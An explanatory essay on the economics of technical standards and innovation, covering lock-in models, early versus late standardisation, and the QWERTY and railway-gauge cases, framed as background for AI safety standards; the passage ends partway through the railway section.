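# Do common technical standards speed up or slow down innovation? The evidence, and what it implies for AI safety standards

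## What technical standards are and how innovation is measured

A technical standard is a specification that many producers follow. Some standards are documents that a committee approved, such as the one that sets the size of A4 paper. Others began as the way one successful product worked, which rivals then copied. Standards cover screw threads, the strength of child car seats, how web pages reach browsers, and the records factories keep about defects.

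Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether settling on one standard helps an industry invent or traps it in an early choice. *Standards and innovation*, a 2022 review by Blind published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls the idea that standards constrain innovation a "widely held popular belief" and grants that it is sometimes true. Blind concludes that the theoretical arguments on balance favour standards, provided that the drafting is open and patents do not block use. This conclusion deserves some caution because ISO's business is writing standards.

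The dispute has returned because companies, governments and standards bodies (organisations in which interested parties write standards together) are drafting safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) while the practices are still changing. The best-known historical cases, such as the QWERTY keyboard layout and the VHS video format, concern compatibility, whereas AI safety standards mostly govern quality and procedure. Many statistical studies look at quality-management or environmental standards, or count all of a country's standards at once, and Blind found few that deal with compatibility. So it matters which kind of standard a study looked at and what it counted as innovation.

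### Kinds of standard

Official definitions of a standard are narrower than everyday use. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, gives the international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. A video format does not meet this definition just by outselling its rivals, but economists routinely call such a format a standard, and the term here covers both. *Revised Circular A-119* (2016), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructions to federal agencies on using standards, includes test methods, terminology, data formats and management practices, but leaves out codes of ethics and rules of professional conduct.

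*The Economics of Standardization* (Swann 2010), a report for the British government, distinguishes eight purposes that a standard can serve. Five kinds of standard are enough for reading the evidence.

An *interoperability standard* lets products from different makers work together. The USB plug is an example. Before it, keyboards, mice and printers came with many incompatible connectors, according to *Standards and Innovation* (2025), a review by Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam for the UK's innovation agency.

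A *safety or quality standard* sets a minimum level of safety or performance, or a procedure meant to achieve it. Rules on what a carton of milk may contain are an example, and they help because the buyer cannot inspect the milk. In a 1995 poll of about 1,000 British adults, 18% mentioned conformity with a British Standard when asked how they reassured themselves that household products were safe, according to a study that Swann cites.

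A variety-reducing standard cuts the number of sizes or models so that manufacturers can produce each in bulk. Where countries lack a common standard for wooden pallets and use different sizes, exporters have to move their goods from one size of pallet to another and keep pallets of each size in stock.

Measurement and terminology standards ensure that a kilogram of flour is the same amount in every shop. They also matter to inventors, because a firm can prove to a sceptical customer that its product is better only if both trust the measurement.

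Management-procedure standards apply to the organisation rather than its products. The best known is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. A bakery with an ISO 9001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it documents its processes and corrects its failures, but this does not prove that its bread is good.

A single standard can belong to several of these kinds. The shipping container standard reduced variety and also made ships, cranes and lorries compatible. Either change could have affected innovation, and researchers cannot separate the two effects by counting standards.

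### Where standards come from, and when they bind

Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind (2017), in *Multi-mode standardisation*, group standards by whether they come from markets, committees or governments. In markets, rival designs compete until one prevails, as VHS did over Betamax in home video. In committees, interested parties negotiate a single text before they put it into use, as they did for ISO 9001. Governments can write a standard themselves or impose one that others wrote. An early example is France's official definition of its measures in the 18th century.

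The routes to a standard differ in when the choice is made. A committee chooses before products reach the market, so users never see the losing designs in use. A market chooses afterwards, which strands the people who bought the losing product. A government can step in at either point. Much of the debate over early and late standardisation (agreeing before or after people have tried the rival technologies) is about this trade-off. Many important cases mix the routes, including the shipping container and GSM, the European mobile telephone standard.

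The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, defines a "standard" as optional and calls a compulsory document a "technical regulation". The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* makes the same distinction for American exporters.

In practice, a voluntary standard can easily gain legal force. OMB requires US federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of government-written ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency can do so by citing a standard in a regulation, which gives a text that engineers wrote for voluntary use the force of law. Under the European Union's "New Approach", the European Commission sets broad aims and asks standards bodies for the technical detail, and a firm that follows the resulting standard is presumed to comply with the law. The prospect of legal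 force can also affect how a standard is drafted. Wiegmann and colleagues report research by Meyer in which the prospect of a mandatory standard drew in parties who would otherwise have stayed away, and agreement became harder or impossible.

Commercial pressure can make a standard as binding as a law. A manufacturer may be legally free to ignore the prevailing mobile standard, but few people will buy a phone that cannot connect to the network.

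### Design standards and performance standards

A *design standard* prescribes how to build or do something. A *performance standard* sets the required result and leaves the method open. For a fire door, a design standard might require solid oak 45 millimetres thick, while a performance standard might require that the door hold back a fire for thirty minutes. An inventor whose lighter composite door meets the thirty-minute requirement can sell it under the performance standard, but would first have to persuade the committee to rewrite the design standard to sell it under that one.

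Official policy strongly favours performance standards. OMB tells agencies to prefer them "where feasible and appropriate", and the WTO code of good practice asks standards bodies to do the same. Both allow exceptions, which are useful because a performance standard needs a test that measures the result. If nobody can yet measure how safe a product is, drafters have little choice but to describe methods they believe to be safe. Many standards combine performance requirements with prescribed methods.

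Standards that let companies choose how to comply do not always lead to major innovations. The Netherlands tightened its compulsory energy-performance requirement for new houses between 1996 and 2003. Builders responded with incremental innovations in design and construction, according to Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam's summary of a study by de Vries and Verhagen.

### Network effects, switching costs and lock-in

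The fear that a standard can trap an industry rests mostly on *network effects*, in which each user gains when more people use compatible products. The gain can be direct, as with telephones, or come through complementary goods. Blind gives the example of electric cars. More charging stations attract more buyers, and more cars justify more stations.

An invented example illustrates the trap. Suppose 100 people use an old messaging system. Each person gets £20 of value from its features and £1 for every other person they can reach, for a total of £119. A new system has features worth £50 to each person and the same £1 per person reached. Moving to it costs each person £10 in new equipment and relearning (the *switching cost*).

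If all 100 moved, each would end up with £139 (50 + 99 − 10), which is £20 more than they get now. But a user who moves alone gets only £40, because there is nobody on the new system to talk to, so everyone stays. A newcomer has no switching cost but still picks the old system, because it offers £120 against £50 for the new one. This adds one to the *installed base*, the users and equipment already committed to the old technology.

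The trap ends once 40 people have moved. The next user then gets £80 by moving and £79 by staying, and the remaining users also have reason to move.

*Lock-in* means staying with a technology because switching costs too much, even when a better one exists. Blind counts lost network benefits among the costs of switching, and in the example they are by far the larger part. Staying is sometimes the right decision. If the new system's features were worth £25 instead of £50, each user would have £114 after a complete move, compared with £119 from staying. To show that lock-in did harm, a historian has to show that the better technology's advantage exceeded the cost of switching to it. Formal models of lock-in make this condition precise.

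An interoperability standard that lets users of the old and new systems reach one another removes this trap, because a single user can switch alone and still get the full £139. A standard that covers only the old system adds to the installed base that a newcomer must overcome. Blind therefore lists compatibility both as a way out of old technologies and as a cause of lock-in.

None of this carries over directly to a fire door, because a household gains nothing from its neighbours having the same model. A safety standard can still keep an industry from changing its technology, since firms have paid for certificates, regulators have approved one method, and customers distrust a product that lacks the familiar mark. Whether these barriers are nearly as strong as network effects is an empirical question.

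### What counts as innovation

The usual definition of innovation comes from the *Oslo Manual* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which Blind quotes. An innovation is a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from what the firm had before and that the firm has put on the market or into use. This excludes ideas that stay in a laboratory but includes products that are new only to the firm, even if competitors have sold something similar for years. Researchers also separate incremental innovation, which improves an existing technology, from radical innovation, which replaces it with a different one.

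Since no instrument measures innovation directly, studies rely on stand-ins.

| Yardstick | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions that someone thought worth protecting | Unpatented improvements, much software and procedure, and the huge differences in value between patents |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | Effort | Results; two firms duplicating each other's work count twice |
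| Sales of new products | Novelty that customers pay for | Better processes; also the difference between a first invention and a late imitation |
| Productivity | Output gained from all improvements together | Where the gain came from: invention, copying or larger scale |
| Speed of adoption | How fast a technology reaches its users | Whether anybody is working on its successor |

Standards can distort measures of innovation as well as affect innovation itself. When a standard relies on a patented technique, everyone who follows it must use that patent, so firms have a motive to file patents around a coming standard whether or not they have invented more. Standards can also discourage patenting. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam describe research in which firms treat standard-setting as a substitute for patenting, so a fall in patents may partly reflect engineers' time going to committees. Blind,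 Kenney, Leiponen and colleagues (2023), in a journal article also called *Standards and innovation*, point out that standards often define the metrics people use to assess innovation.

The same standard can appear to help or hurt innovation depending on how innovation is measured. Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp studied smart grids, electricity networks that use digital communication to balance supply and demand. After standards were introduced, patenting fell, and large firms accounted for the fall, but more firms with no earlier smart-grid inventions entered the field. This is a loss if innovation is measured by the number of inventions, but it may not be if the measure is the range of inventors. The choice of measure also matters across the wider literature. Foucart and Li note in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* that studies of national economies and industries generally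 link standards to growth, while evidence on innovation inside firms is mixed.

The most damaging mistake in measuring innovation is to confuse fast adoption with fast invention. For example, one country might fix a standard for a new technology in year two and have nine in ten households using it by year eight. Another might let three designs compete and reach only half its households by year eight, but release a markedly better generation in year twelve, five years before the first country does. A study that compared adoption in year eight would rank the first country as more innovative. That country did spread the existing technology faster, which is worth a great deal to the people who got it sooner, but the study would have no evidence on how quickly the next invention arrives.

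Growth studies share this limit. Many use the number of standards in a national catalogue to explain productivity, and Swann reports that Blind and Grupp, early contributors to that work, regarded the count as a good measure of how far technology had diffused. A positive result is favorable evidence about diffusion, but it doesn't show whether the same standards hastened or delayed replacements.

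Swann's example of Lotus 1-2-3 falls between the two. After it became the standard spreadsheet for personal computers and its maker opened some of its code, outside firms produced a rush of innovative add-ons. These firms were *complementors*, makers of products that build on a standard they did not write. Their add-ons were real inventions, but all of them relied on the spreadsheet staying in place.

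### Why cause is hard to establish

HZN's definition includes a note that standards should be based on the "consolidated results" of science, technology and experience. Committees that follow this advice write standards when a technology has begun to mature, which is also when invention in it tends to slow.

Suppose inventors file 100, 160 and 200 patents in three successive years, a committee then publishes a standard, and filings over the next three years are 180, 130 and 90. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the standard caused the decline, because filings could rise and fall the same way without a standard if inventors had already solved the technology's main problems. That progress may even have led to the standard, if engineers agreed on a text because they had little left to argue about.

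The bias can also make standards look better for innovation than they are. Blind observes that most studies treat standards as if they came from outside the innovation system, although research prompts new standards, and more innovative firms and countries take a larger part in writing them. An inventive industry will then have many standards and many new products, even if the standards contribute nothing. Studies of certified firms have the same problem. One, using data from company websites, found a close link between seeking certification to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, and successful product innovation. The study does not claim that certification caused the innovation, and rightly, since well-run firms may be good at both.

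Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing a standardised technology with a similar one that has no standard, or by using long data series to model first what led to the standard and then what followed from it. Blind suggests randomised trials, in which some companies implement a standard and a control group does not. That could work for a management procedure, but probably not for a telephone network, where the standard is only useful if everybody has it.

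## What economic models predict about lock-in and timing

In the messaging example, 100 people stayed on a worse system because none of them would move first. In the 1980s economists began using formal models to test whether people who think ahead could get stuck in the same way. The answer depends on what users know about one another and on how many have already committed. Economists later used models to compare agreeing on a standard before trying the alternatives with agreeing afterward, and to examine whether a shared standard weakens the incentive to improve it.

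### Foresight, doubt and the installed base

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that firms with identical preferences and full information do not get stuck. The same is true in the messaging example if the 100 users choose one at a time and can see earlier choices. Once 99 have moved, the last user also moves, because moving gives £139 and staying gives £20. The 99th user can predict this, and so moves if the previous 98 have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier user, so the first user moves to an empty system, knowing that everybody else will follow. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this literature, notes that this result requires people to trust long chains of reasoning about what others will do.

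Firms can still get trapped on an old standard when they are unsure of each other's preferences. Suppose two firms share an old standard. A firm that likes the new standard gains 3 if both move. A firm that moves alone loses 6, and the firm it leaves behind loses 2. Each firm knows its own preference and believes there is a 60% chance that the other likes the new standard. A firm that dislikes the new standard would rather stay behind than follow.

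A firm that likes the new standard and moves first has a 60% chance of gaining 3 and a 40% chance of losing 6. Its expected payoff is −0.6, so it waits. In 36% of cases both firms like the new standard, but neither moves first, so each misses a gain of 3. Economists call this *excess inertia*, which means that users switch to a new technology more slowly than would be best for them as a group.

Talking solves the problem in this example, because a firm that likes the new standard loses nothing by telling the other. Farrell and Saloner found that talk removes excess inertia when both firms want to move, but increases it when they disagree and one firm would gain more from the change than the other would lose. The first result supports one of the simplest arguments for standards committees, that they let firms discover they want the same thing.

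Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, added users who arrive gradually and an installed base that cannot switch. With these additions, foresight no longer prevents inefficient outcomes, because a change can hurt two different groups. The first people to buy the new technology have few compatible users for some time, and if they refuse to accept that, the result is excess inertia. Existing users of the old technology lose because their network stops growing, but they have no say in what newcomers buy. If newcomers ignore that loss, the result can be *excess momentum*, which means switching more readily than is best for users as a whole.

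Lai (2009), in *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*, analyzes a version in which a technology's value rises linearly with the number of users. The table applies it to two invented cases. In both, one new user arrives each year and stays for good, and the interest rate is 10%. From the fourth row down, amounts are lifetime totals in today's money.

| | Excess inertia | Excess momentum |
|---|---|---|
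| Old technology, value per year | £40, plus £1 per user | £10, plus £1 per user |
| New technology, value per year | £13, plus £3 per user | £45, plus £1 per user |
| Installed base of the old technology | 5 | 20 |
| First newcomer picks new, all later users follow | £430 | £550 |
| First newcomer picks new, nobody follows | £130 | £450 |
| First newcomer picks old, later users do too | £550 | £400 |
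| First newcomer picks old, nobody else does | £450 | £300 |
| Newcomers' choice | Old | New |
| Effect of a change on all newcomers together | +£800 | +£1,500 |
| Effect of a change on the installed base | −£500 | −£2,000 |
| Net effect of a change | +£300 | −£500 |

In the inertia case, the first newcomer would rather be the last person to join the old technology (worth £450 to them) than the first to join a new one that everybody later adopts (£430). A change would leave them £120 worse off than if the old network had thrived. This loss is £20 smaller for each year later that a person arrives, so people who arrive after the sixth year would gain from the change. They cannot compensate the early adopters, so the change never happens.

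In the momentum case, a newcomer is better off choosing the new technology even if nobody else adopts it. Each newcomer gains £150, but each of the 20 existing users loses £100 in benefits from future network growth, and together they lose more than the newcomers gain.

In the conditions behind the table, the old technology's yearly value is a + bn for n users, the new one's is c + dn, the installed base is N and the interest rate is r.

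- Newcomers pick the new technology, whatever they expect others to do, if c − a − bN > b/r.
- They reject it, whatever they expect, if c − a − bN < −d/r.
- A change benefits everybody taken together if c − a − 2bN + 2(d − b)/r > 0.

When newcomers decide whether to adopt a new technology, they weigh only their own loss of compatibility with the installed base. The total for all users includes that loss twice, because existing users also lose compatibility with the newcomers. This is why a large installed base can produce either error.

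Between the first two conditions, either technology can win, depending on what buyers expect, so a seller can win by announcing its product early. Some buyers then wait, which slows the old network's growth and gives the new one more users at launch. An incumbent can instead cut its price temporarily, until it has too many users for a newcomer to overcome. Farrell and Saloner found that both tactics can raise or lower total welfare. A standards body presumably has a similar influence on people about to buy when it announces a forthcoming standard.

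Farrell and Saloner's other model in the 1986 paper has no newcomers. Two users of an old technology get random chances to switch to a new one. Suppose that each year a user loses 1 by staying behind alone, loses 4 by having moved alone, and gains 5 when both are on the new technology. If chances come once in ten years on average and the interest rate is 10%, moving first is worthwhile for a user who expects the other never to move first. But each user would do better if the other went first and took the loss of 4, so the switch may still happen, but late. Economists call this the penguin effect, after penguins that wait for another to test the water.

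With other payoffs, the same model predicts too much switching. If a user loses 10 by being left behind, loses 1 by moving alone and gains only 2 when both move, each user moves at the first chance, although both would be better off staying with the old technology.

An installed base also tends to sustain itself. *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988) described how this worked for computer makers. A larger base justified more software and a wider service network, which attracted more buyers. Users had also adapted their accounts to one maker's machines and trained their staff on them, so switching cost far more than the price of the hardware. A successful maker could therefore keep prospering even after its products fell behind.

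Farrell and Klemperer conclude that the long-run outcome depends mainly on what early users preferred and knew, whether the error is inertia or momentum. So it matters how much early users can know.

### Agreeing before or after trying the alternatives

*Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) compares early with late standardisation. Two users choose between two incompatible technologies in each of two periods. A technology's value becomes known to both users only after at least one of them has used it for a period. Each user gets the value of their chosen technology, plus a network gain if the other user has the same one. Switching after the first period costs a fixed amount.

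If the users agree on one technology at the start, they get the network gain in both periods. They never learn what the other technology was worth, because Choi assumes that switching is too expensive for them to abandon a disappointing choice for an untried one. If each user instead tries a different technology, they give up the network gain in the first period, and in the second the user with the worse technology may switch.

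In one example that meets Choi's assumptions, each technology is worth £0 per period to each user with probability one half, £40 with probability one quarter and £120 with probability one quarter, independently of the other. The network gain is £7 per user, and the second period counts as much as the first. Two users who have agreed on a technology worth £0 would stay with it, because switching costs £48 and the untried technology is worth only £40 on average.

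Early agreement gives each user 2 × (40 + 7) = £94.

If they try one each, the user with the worse technology switches if the difference in value plus the £7 network gain exceeds £48, so the difference must be more than £41. The other user also gains £7 from the switch, so switching benefits the pair if the difference is more than £34.

| Difference in value | Probability | User with the worse technology | Joint gain if that user switches |
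|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 3/8 | Stays | −£34 |
| £40 | 1/4 | Stays | £6 |
| £80 | 1/8 | Switches | £46 |
| £120 | 1/4 | Switches | £86 |

The inefficiency is in the second row. Switching would bring that user £47 and cost £48, so the user stays, although a switch would make the pair £6 better off. Trying both technologies is therefore worth about £93.60 to each user, compared with about £94.40 if the user in the second row switched. People who foresee that this user won't switch choose early agreement, which is worth £94, although trying both and then settling on the better one would be best for them.

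Choi's main result is that too few users converge after experiments, and because users expect this, they agree too early too often. Choi proves the direction of the error, but its size can be small. In this example it costs each user less than 40 pence out of £94. If each technology has only two possible values and switching costs more than the network gain, the error never changes the users' choice. This is because any difference in value too small to make a user switch is also too small to repay the network gain lost in the first period.

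When the network gain is larger than the switching cost, each user would rather join the other than stay apart, so either technology can become the standard. They may settle on the worse technology if its user refuses to switch, or both may switch at once and still use different technologies.

Choi also finds that the case for experiments is stronger when the network gain and the switching cost are small, when the future matters more, and when the technologies' values are very uncertain and do not move together. People learn more from trying two different approaches than from trying two slight variations on one design. The model can also describe research. Sony and Philips developed the compact disc together, which corresponds to early agreement. They later developed rival digital recording formats, the MiniDisc and the Digital Compact Cassette, which corresponds to each trying a different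 technology.

Choi warns against judging such decisions by their results. The fair test is what people knew when they decided. An industry that agrees early never finds out what the rejected technology would have been worth, so its decision is hard to fault. But if an industry experiments and the rivals turn out much alike, the experiment looks like a waste. Choi suggests that this may be why people usually associate standardisation with success.

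### Standards that depend on later discoveries

Governments sometimes set a standard before anyone has a working product. Choi reports Jensen and Thursby's finding that, in such cases, only a standard that depends on later discoveries is sure to raise welfare. *Patent Races, Product Standards, and International Competition* (Jensen and Thursby, 1991) models a foreign firm that leads in developing the better of two similar products and a domestic firm that works on the inferior one. The domestic government makes its own firm's product the standard, which shuts the foreign product out of the home market.

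This work was motivated by high-definition television. In 1988 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required new broadcasts to be compatible with existing channels. A Japanese system already worked as a prototype but needed adaptation to meet this requirement, while the American alternative existed only on paper.

In Jensen and Thursby's numerical example, once both products exist, the standard brings the domestic firm 21 more per year and costs domestic consumers 19.5, a net gain of 1.5. But if the foreign product arrives first, consumers lose 24.5 a year until the domestic one appears, and nobody at home gains. At a discount rate of 5%, the later gain outweighs this loss only if the domestic firm takes less than about 15 months on average to catch up.

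A government in that position would want to drop its standard. Firms can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt the original announcement. The FCC had already reversed itself once, in the 1950s, when it dropped its colour television standard after a better system appeared.

Jensen and Thursby's alternative is a conditional standard. The better product becomes the standard if the domestic firm invents it, or if the foreign firm invents it and licenses it for a small fee. Otherwise the domestic product becomes the standard. Under this rule, the home country can expect to be better off at every stage than with no standard.

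The result is weaker than Choi's one-line version suggests. It holds only if both firms find the licence worth having, it counts only the home country's welfare, and the domestic firm may give up its own research and wait for the licence. The published version under the same title, Jensen and Thursby (1996), claims only that simple standards "can be" inconsistent over time. The simple standard fails because it commits people to one research outcome before anyone has seen the results, and that problem does carry over to other settings.

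### Whether a shared standard weakens the incentive to improve it

In Choi's model, the technologies' values are fixed from the start and users only have to discover them. In Cabral and Salant's *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (2009), two firms can improve their technology through research, and they can share one standard or keep two incompatible ones. To succeed with probability p in a given period, a firm has to spend p²/2 on research, so each equal increase in probability costs more than the last. Under one standard, both firms get any improvement that either makes. Under two, a firm that succeeds alone becomes the leader. The firms then agree on the better technology, but the leader bargains for more than half of the gain.

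Write G for what each firm gains from an improvement they share equally, L for the leader's gain and M for the laggard's, with L + M = 2G. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit in the next period, and q is the rival's probability of success. The net return to a little more effort is then:

- one shared standard: δ(1 − q)G − p
- two standards: δ[(1 − q)L + q(G − M)] − p

Under one standard, firms have an incentive to free-ride, because a firm that fails still gets its rival's improvement if the rival succeeds. Its own success therefore matters only if the rival fails. Under two standards, success when the rival fails pays more than it would under one standard, because L is larger than G. Success also pays something when the rival succeeds, because it keeps the firm from falling behind.

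Each firm raises its effort until further effort would bring no net return. Because the firms are alike, p equals q, and each firm's effort is δG/(1 + δG) under one standard and δL/(1 + δG) under two. With δ = 0.9, G = 0.5, L = 0.6 and M = 0.4, each firm succeeds with probability 0.31 under one standard and 0.37 under two. The chance that at least one firm succeeds in a given period is 52% under one standard and 61% under two.

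Two standards can speed up innovation and still be the worse choice, even for the firms. In the example, each firm's expected gain after paying for research is about 0.188 with one standard and 0.203 with two, so separate standards are worth having only if a period of incompatibility costs each firm less than the difference, about 0.016. Cabral and Salant's formal result likewise requires that the short-run cost of incompatibility is small, and also that the leader's profits do not greatly exceed the laggard's. Under those conditions, the firms choose to stay incompatible until one of them makes the improvement, even though agreeing on a standard would cost nothing and raise their profits immediately.

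Cabral and Salant based their model on mobile telephony, where Europe mandated one second-generation standard and the United States let operators choose. Their conclusion that a mandate can harm the public depends on customers being able to call people on other networks, as they could in that industry. If incompatibility raises prices a lot, a mandated standard may be better for consumers even though research slows.

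The model also assumes an extreme form of sharing, as Cabral and Salant acknowledge. Under a single standard, a firm's rival gets every improvement for free. A firm that could charge royalties for its contribution would keep more of the gain and have more reason to invest.

Delaying agreement on a standard is sometimes better in both Choi's model and Cabral and Salant's, but the two lead to different advice. Choi's users agree too early and would benefit from help converging after they experiment, such as lower switching costs. In Cabral and Salant's model, firms already delay agreement on their own, and the danger is that a regulator will stop them.

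### When a government should step in

A government that wants to influence the choice also has a timing problem, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age* (1987). He used the term "narrow windows" for the short periods in which a modest push can still decide which technology wins. He called public agencies "blind giants" because they have the most power over the outcome at the start, when they know least about the rival technologies. David suggested that policy could try to keep the market from committing too soon.

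Cabral and Kretschmer model a contest between two standards in *Standards battles and public policy*. One buyer arrives in each period and picks a standard. Buyers get a value of 1 from the standard they prefer and 0 from the other, plus a network gain for each existing user of the one they pick. The better standard is the one that more than half of all buyers prefer, but the government does not know which it is. It can only watch what people buy, and it may intervene once by steering some purchases.

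If each user adds 0.1 to a standard's value for buyers, a lead of more than ten users gives that standard a network advantage greater than 1. This outweighs any buyer's preference for the other standard, so the leader gets every later sale.

A government that cares mostly about current users should back the leader immediately, because most existing users gain from its growth. A very patient government should wait until the lead reaches ten, the last moment before lock-in, and then steer five purchases to the laggard, which halves the lead. The leader will probably still win if it is better, but the laggard gets another chance if the leader was only lucky. For governments between these extremes, Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that the best policy may be to do nothing.

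The patient policy depends on knowing exactly when lock-in begins, because the best moment to act is also the last possible one. A real agency does not know the size of the network gain that precisely. It can learn more by waiting, but it may then act too late, and the model leaves out that risk.

A government can also set a standard unintentionally by being a large customer. In the late 1950s about a dozen nuclear reactor designs were competing, and none was clearly the best. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines. Cabral and Kretschmer write that the industry had already locked in to that design by the time a civilian market developed. The economist Robin Cowan reports that the design is considered inferior to others.

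### What the models leave out

Choi's model leaves out converters, which are devices or programs that let incompatible technologies work together. Farrell and Timothy Simcoe (2011) list converters as one of four routes to compatibility, along with separate choices by users, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader. A good converter removes most of the disadvantage of moving first, and therefore much of the case for early agreement. IBM built some models of its System/360 computers, introduced in 1964, to imitate its earlier machines. According to Saloner, this helped IBM move its existing customers to the new computers.

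The models also treat agreement as permanent, or nearly so. Cabral and Salant's firms can never leave a shared standard, and Choi's users never abandon an early one. But standards bodies do revise their texts, and revision can make early agreement better than experimenting. If the switching cost in the example of Choi's model falls from £48 to £20, two users who agreed early on a technology worth £0 would move together to the untried one. Early agreement is then worth £104 to each user, compared with about £103 if each tries a different technology. Choi found that lower switching costs favour experiments, but that holds only while the costs are high enough to keep users on a bad early choice.

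For safety and quality standards, the most important feature of these models is the network gain, which most of them depend on and which a product such as a fire door lacks. If the network gain in the example is zero and switching costs £48 again, early agreement is worth £80 to each user and trying one each is worth £91. Compatibility was the only advantage of early agreement in Choi's model, so without it there is no reason to agree early. The case for an early safety standard has to rest on something else, such as buyers' inability to judge quality for themselves or harm to people who have no say in the choice.

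None of the models includes such outsiders, but the original example, with its £7 network gain, allows a rough calculation. If a technology worth £0 to its users also does £10 of damage to other people per user in each period, the expected damage over the two periods is £10 per user with early agreement and £8.75 with one technology each. The second figure is lower because experiments help users abandon the bad technology. If the £120 technology does the damage instead, the figures are £5 and about £6.90, because experiments lead users towards the technology that they like and that harms others.

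Experimenting therefore protects outsiders from a harmful technology if the technology also disappoints its users, but otherwise exposes them to the harm. It also works only if results become public, as Choi assumes, but they won't if a firm hides a fault. None of the models includes an accident so severe that people cannot recover from it and use what they learned. A rule that identified the harmful technology before anybody used it would prevent the damage whether or not users were disappointed, but to write that rule a committee would need the knowledge that Choi's users get only by trying the technology.

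## Historical cases: keyboards, railway gauges and television

Models show that sensible buyers can end up on the wrong technology, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether this has happened in real industries. Economists have argued longest over the typewriter.

### The keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY keyboard layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce jams. The gun maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, and Remington's mechanics nearly finished the layout.

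In 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon had designs that did not need the layout, some of which had no type arms to jam. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters used the Ideal keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type arms began offering QWERTY as an option.

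David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Employers wanted the layout that most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists could not easily relearn, manufacturers adopted Remington's layout, and its small early lead became permanent.

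The standard did not stop invention. Manufacturers put the familiar layout on new mechanisms, and inventors patented seven improved layouts in the United States and Britain between 1909 and 1924, though hardly anybody adopted them. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented the best-known rival in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra output from Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early, and on "the wrong system".

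Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed the evidence for that verdict. They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In one of the experiments, a 1956 trial for the US General Services Administration, Earle Strong retrained ten government typists on the Dvorak layout. The typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group who kept practising on QWERTY.

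According to Kay (2011), *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% ahead of QWERTY. These gains are much smaller than the 20–40% claimed in an Apple advertisement that David quoted, but they all favour Dvorak. Kay also found that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem of 1873, a problem later machines did not have.

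Whether retraining typists is worthwhile depends heavily on how much faster they become. If retraining takes 100 hours, as in Strong's trial, and typing then becomes 5% faster, a typist needs roughly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time typing, to make up the lost time. An employer whose staff might leave within the year has little reason to pay for that. If typists could make up the lost time in ten days, almost any employer should want the retraining.

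Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, separate three situations in which an early choice persists. The choice may do no harm. It may turn out badly even though people chose sensibly given what they knew. Or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided, or could still correct, for less than the correction is worth. Only the last is a market failure, and they read David's claim about the Navy tests as describing one, which is why the ten-day figure matters so much to the argument.

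David replied in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) that the critics had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He argued that economic theory does not predict that a market with network effects will pick the best option, so people who believe it did should have to show it. He declined to argue over typing speeds. He added that a proper account would include the costs of a poor layout on every generation of manual typewriter, not only its cost today.

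David also answered the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. He called her argument circular because it assumes that markets always correct their own failures. His reply is fair if the gain is small and workers take their training elsewhere, but much weaker if retraining pays for itself in ten days, because a single employer could recover the cost before most typists left.

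David's point about the burden of proof means we cannot presume that QWERTY was best, but it does not show that QWERTY was worse. An early lead and the cost of retraining explain why the layout lasted after its engineering purpose had gone. This may have made typists a few per cent slower, but the evidence does not show that keeping QWERTY was a large, easily corrected mistake. It is also little help in judging the industry's choice in the 1890s, when the alternative was the Ideal keyboard and Dvorak's did not yet exist.

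### Railway gauges

Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the rails. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) traces it railway by railway. The first commercial railways in North America, which opened between 1830 and 1832, used four different gauges. Most of their engineers were copying the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in England. Its builder, George Stephenson, had added half an inch to the gauge of the mining railways around Newcastle, making it 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm). Some American visitors took away only the idea that rails should be about five feet apart.

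Early railway lines served local needs, and few people expected them to join up. New lines usually copied a neighbour's gauge, so each region adopted that of its first successful line. Much of Ohio ended up with 4 feet 10 inches, reportedly because the promoters of one line liked the whistle of a locomotive left over from a cancelled order and built their track to fit it. Some companies chose a different gauge deliberately. The New York and Erie Railroad used six feet partly to keep its traffic from moving to rival lines. By the 1860s North America had nine gauge regions, and freight crossing between them had to be moved to other wagons or have its wagons' wheels changed.

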